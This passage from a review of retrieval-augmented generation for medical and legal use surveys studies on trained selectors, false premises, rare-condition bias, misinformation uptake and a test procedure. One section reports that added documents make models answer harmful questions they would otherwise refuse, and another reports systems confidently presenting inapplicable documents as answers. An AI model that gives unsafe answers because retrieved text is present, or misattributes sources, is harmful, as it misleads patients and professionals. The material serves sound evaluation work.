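The critic's benefit depended on which model wrote the answers. With GPT-4o, the loss was 1.9 points with the critic and 6.9 with an ordinary cross-encoder. With Llama 3 8B, the losses were 6.7 and 8.7, so most of the harm remained. Declining to answer helped more. When the system answered only the half of the altered questions on which the critic was most confident, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 78.0%, but it also declined about a quarter of the questions it would have answered correctly.

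The test questions contained the same three kinds of alteration as the training questions, so the results probably overstate how well the method works. When Liu and colleagues left false premises out of the training, accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 50.2% to 45.4%. On TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, CoRM-RAG scored only half a point higher than the GPT-4o reranker. None of the test sets focuses on law or medicine, where a premise may be true of most patients but false for a particular one.

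*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) supports the basic idea, though it did not test a selector. The study used health questions about treatments, worded either neutrally or in a way that assumed the wrong answer, such as "My doctor told me that" followed by a false claim. On 27 questions about everyday treatments, GPT-5 without documents was right 81.6% of the time with neutral wording and 66.7% with the false premise. With one reliable document, it was right 98.7% of the time with either wording.

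### Better search scores without better answers

In one study of policy documents, training a retriever improved its search scores but not the system's answers. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) worked with AGORA, an archive of 947 laws, standards and other documents about AI. They used contrastive training to fine-tune ColBERTv2, a retriever that compares a question and a passage token by token. They also trained the generator, Mistral 7B, on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The table shows answer accuracy on 300 questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

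| Retriever | Original generator | Preference-trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.580 | 0.559 |

The original generator scored 0.581 without documents, so the fine-tuned retriever removed the small benefit of retrieval. These differences are modest for 300 questions, but the fine-tuned retriever did not do better in any comparison.

The reason may be that fine-tuning caused the retriever to miss more of the relevant passages. The generator reads the top 20 passages, and the share of relevant passages found there fell from 0.585 to about 0.5. Fine-tuning did move the first relevant passage higher in the list, raising the average of 1/rank from 0.642 to as much as 0.748. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned versions, because annotators had labelled only passages that the original retriever found. Even so, a developer who looked only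 at the top of the list would have seen an improvement that the generator did not benefit from.

The paper also reports that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident false answers when the archive lacked the right document. One question was which section of the 2026 US defence authorisation act provides for AI research institutes. The archive did not contain that act, so the retriever returned earlier years' versions, and the system sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. For a question about South Korea's public sector, the retriever returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator described those countries' policies as South Korean.

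These examples show how the error happens, but Mathur and colleagues did not count confident false answers before and after fine-tuning, so their claim that better retrieval increases them is plausible but unproven. Training also fixed some errors of this kind. The preference-trained generator did not misdate the defence act, and the fine-tuned retriever confused issuing authorities less often, although it still returned a West Virginia bill for a question about Virginia.

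### Rare conditions and new guidance

A selector can improve on average while getting worse for unusual patients. Training lowers the total loss over all examples, so common cases outweigh exceptions. If 98 of every 100 training questions about a drug concern adults, giving the passage on children's doses a low score adds little to the total loss. New guidance has a similar disadvantage because no training example rewards choosing it yet.

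Some methods also drop difficult cases from training. Liu and colleagues skip a question if none of the passages retrieved with its original wording led to a correct answer. Questions about rare diseases probably fall into this group more often, since fewer documents cover these diseases and the generator has learned less about them. Gaps in coverage can be large. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, searched PubMed for abstracts about 1,476 medicines sold in Australia and ended up with none for 402.

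Direct evidence of this bias is scarce, because studies of trained selectors seldom report results separately for rare conditions. An overall figure can easily hide it. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of relevant passages, and 5% of those passages concern rare conditions. It could reach that figure by keeping 96% of the passages on common conditions and only 76% of those on rare ones:

0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 76% = 95%

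A threshold chosen to keep 95% of passages overall would not prevent this. Developers can instead set a separate threshold for each group that has enough labelled examples and use a looser filter for the others.

### Harmless documents can change what a model refuses

Adding documents can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. The rate of unsafe responses changed markedly in eight of the models. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.3% without the documents to 9.2% with them.

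Harmful text in the documents explains only part of this increase. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets alone Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4% with harmless sets, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes it added information from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

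A follow-up only partly confirms the finding. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set of documents including one that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. On-topic documents without the answer made Qwen2.5 7B more likely to give a harmful response and Phi-4 slightly more likely. The other three models gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Every model gave the fewest harmful responses with random documents, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the effect.

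The clearest danger came from documents that contained the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6.4% of the questions accurately without documents and 41.3% with the answer in the prompt. A selector that is better at finding answers will also be better at finding harmful ones, and there are good reasons for a medical collection to include information about toxic doses.

Neither study tested a trained selector, and their definitions of harm don't fit professional tools well. An and colleagues count tailored financial advice as a risk, but an assistant for financial advisers may be designed to help prepare it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser leave out medical and legal advice because its harm depends so much on context. A hospital or law firm therefore needs its own list of requests that the system should refuse, and should test the system on them again whenever the selector changes.

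### Repeating false or conflicting health information

Models often repeat false health claims that appear in the documents they are given. Amirshahi and colleagues gave each model one document at a time, either a web page that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful, or a false article written by a language model. The table shows how often the answer agreed with the medical evidence when the question was worded neutrally.

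| Questions and model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | False article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: GPT-5 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| COVID-19: GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| Other treatments: GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Other treatments: GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |

The last column shows the most damaging of six ways to produce false articles. Models resisted false claims about COVID-19 much better than claims about lesser-known remedies, such as toothpaste for pimples. The researchers suggest that developers' safety training focused on COVID-19. If so, models are least protected on obscure topics, where a selector may also have had the fewest training examples. The study covers only 49 questions, but the pattern held for all six models tested.

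Amirshahi and colleagues note that false articles can often outrank reliable ones in reranking systems, so a trained selector is not a reliable defence against them. Models were misled less when the prompt also contained a helpful document, and the order of the two documents made little difference. Limiting the collection to trusted publishers removes most false articles before ranking begins.

Trusted sources can still contradict each other. In a study presented at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval, Javadi and colleagues asked five models six standard questions about each medicine. They compared answers based on the five abstracts that ranked highest for similarity and variety, the five that contradicted the other abstracts most, and the five that contradicted them least. They scored the answers by word overlap with official Australian patient leaflets.

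The paper reports that contradictory abstracts lowered this overlap by 18.2% on average, but its results table implies about 12%. Average overlap fell from 0.131 with the highest-ranked abstracts to 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with the most contradictory. Contradiction may therefore explain only about a quarter of the loss, with the rest coming from less relevant text. The overlap scores also do not measure how many answers were medically wrong.

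### Why a genuine citation can mislead

A clinician or lawyer who checks a citation usually asks whether the source exists and supports the statement. A document that doesn't apply to the case can pass both checks. In the invented case of the woman with atrial fibrillation and kidney disease, a system might quote the previous guideline's dose word for word and link to the page. To catch the error, the reader would need to know that a newer edition exists, which the quotation doesn't show.

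Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that answers can mislead patients even when every statement is accurate and comes from a real source. They examined responses to a large set of queries on topics such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures, and found that the systems tended to take facts out of context, omit important sources and reinforce patients' misconceptions. Omission is particularly hard to notice because a reader who checks every citation sees only the documents that the selector kept.

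In law, several citations may also amount to only one source. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool that searches about 4,000 British judgments for sentences similar to a judge's draft. Results with similarity scores of 0.85 or more were often near-copies of the draft text. Such a result may be a much-quoted passage from a leading case or the judge's own earlier writing, but a list of them can look like independent agreement among courts. A legal expert compared four versions and preferred one that did not have the highest average similarity score.

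Neither work measured whether professionals catch these errors. Wong and colleagues analysed responses, and the judges' tool has a planned user study but no results. In the meantime, systems can show the issuer, date, region and patient group beside each quotation, warn when the collection holds a newer edition, and group near-identical passages.

### A test procedure

Developers can look for these errors by running the same questions through the old and new selectors, keeping the generator the same, to see what the new selector changes. They need questions that the selector has not seen in training, each labelled with an agreed answer, the document that supports that answer, and the date, place and type of patient or case the question concerns.

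| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare no documents, selected documents and the correct document | How much of the possible gain the selector achieves | Whether a correct answer came from the document or from memory |
| Remove the correct document | Whether the system declines when evidence is missing | How often evidence is missing in practice |
| Add or substitute an outdated or foreign version | Whether the system follows a rule that does not apply | How often such differences matter in real use |
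| Add a mistaken premise | Whether wording changes the selection or the answer | Which mistakes real users make |
| Separate results by group and severity | Whether an average hides serious harm | Precise error rates for groups with few cases |

In the first test, suppose accuracy is 60% with no documents, 68% with selected documents and 85% with the correct document. The selector has gained 8 of the 25 points that the correct document adds. Better selection alone probably cannot fix most of the 15% of answers that are wrong even with the correct document. Two more conditions, both used by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, are on-topic documents without the answer and random documents. Adding them shows whether errors come from documents that only look relevant or simply from extra text.

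A test that removes the correct document must also remove copies and any other document that gives the same answer. Testers should separately count refusals, wrong answers, and correct answers that no document supports, because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish them. They also need to run the same questions with the correct document in place, since otherwise a system that declined every question would pass.

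Testing an outdated or foreign version of a document takes two trials. The first puts both the right and wrong versions in the collection and tests whether the selector selects the right one. The second includes only the wrong version and tests whether the system detects that no available document applies. Some questions should have the same answer in both versions, to show whether the system also rejects documents that would have been safe to use.

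When a question contains a mistaken premise, testers can swap documents to find out whether the selector or the generator is at fault. They search with a neutral version of the question and a mistaken one, then give the generator each version with each set of documents. If the neutral question gets a wrong answer only with the documents found for the mistaken one, the selector caused the error. If the mistaken question gets a wrong answer even with good documents, the generator needs fixing. Doctors and lawyers should supply the mistaken premises, because those invented by a language model may be easier to spot.

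Results for rare groups need enough cases to mean anything. If a system makes no errors on n questions, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 questions on a rare disease, this is about 10%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300 questions. Few hospitals will have that many for one rare disease, so they may have to combine related conditions or share test sets.

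A new selector can reduce total errors while making dangerous ones more common. Suppose it cuts errors from 40 to 30 per 1,000 questions but raises the number that could seriously harm a patient from two to six. Accuracy rises from 96% to 97%, yet a hospital would have good reason to reject the change. Clinicians should grade the severity of errors without knowing which selector produced them, and count omissions as well as wrong advice.

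A last test should involve the people who will use the system. Researchers could give clinicians or lawyers a mix of sound answers and answers with genuine but inapplicable citations, then count how many of the bad answers they catch. Repeating the test with the date, region and patient group listed beside each quotation would show whether those labels help.
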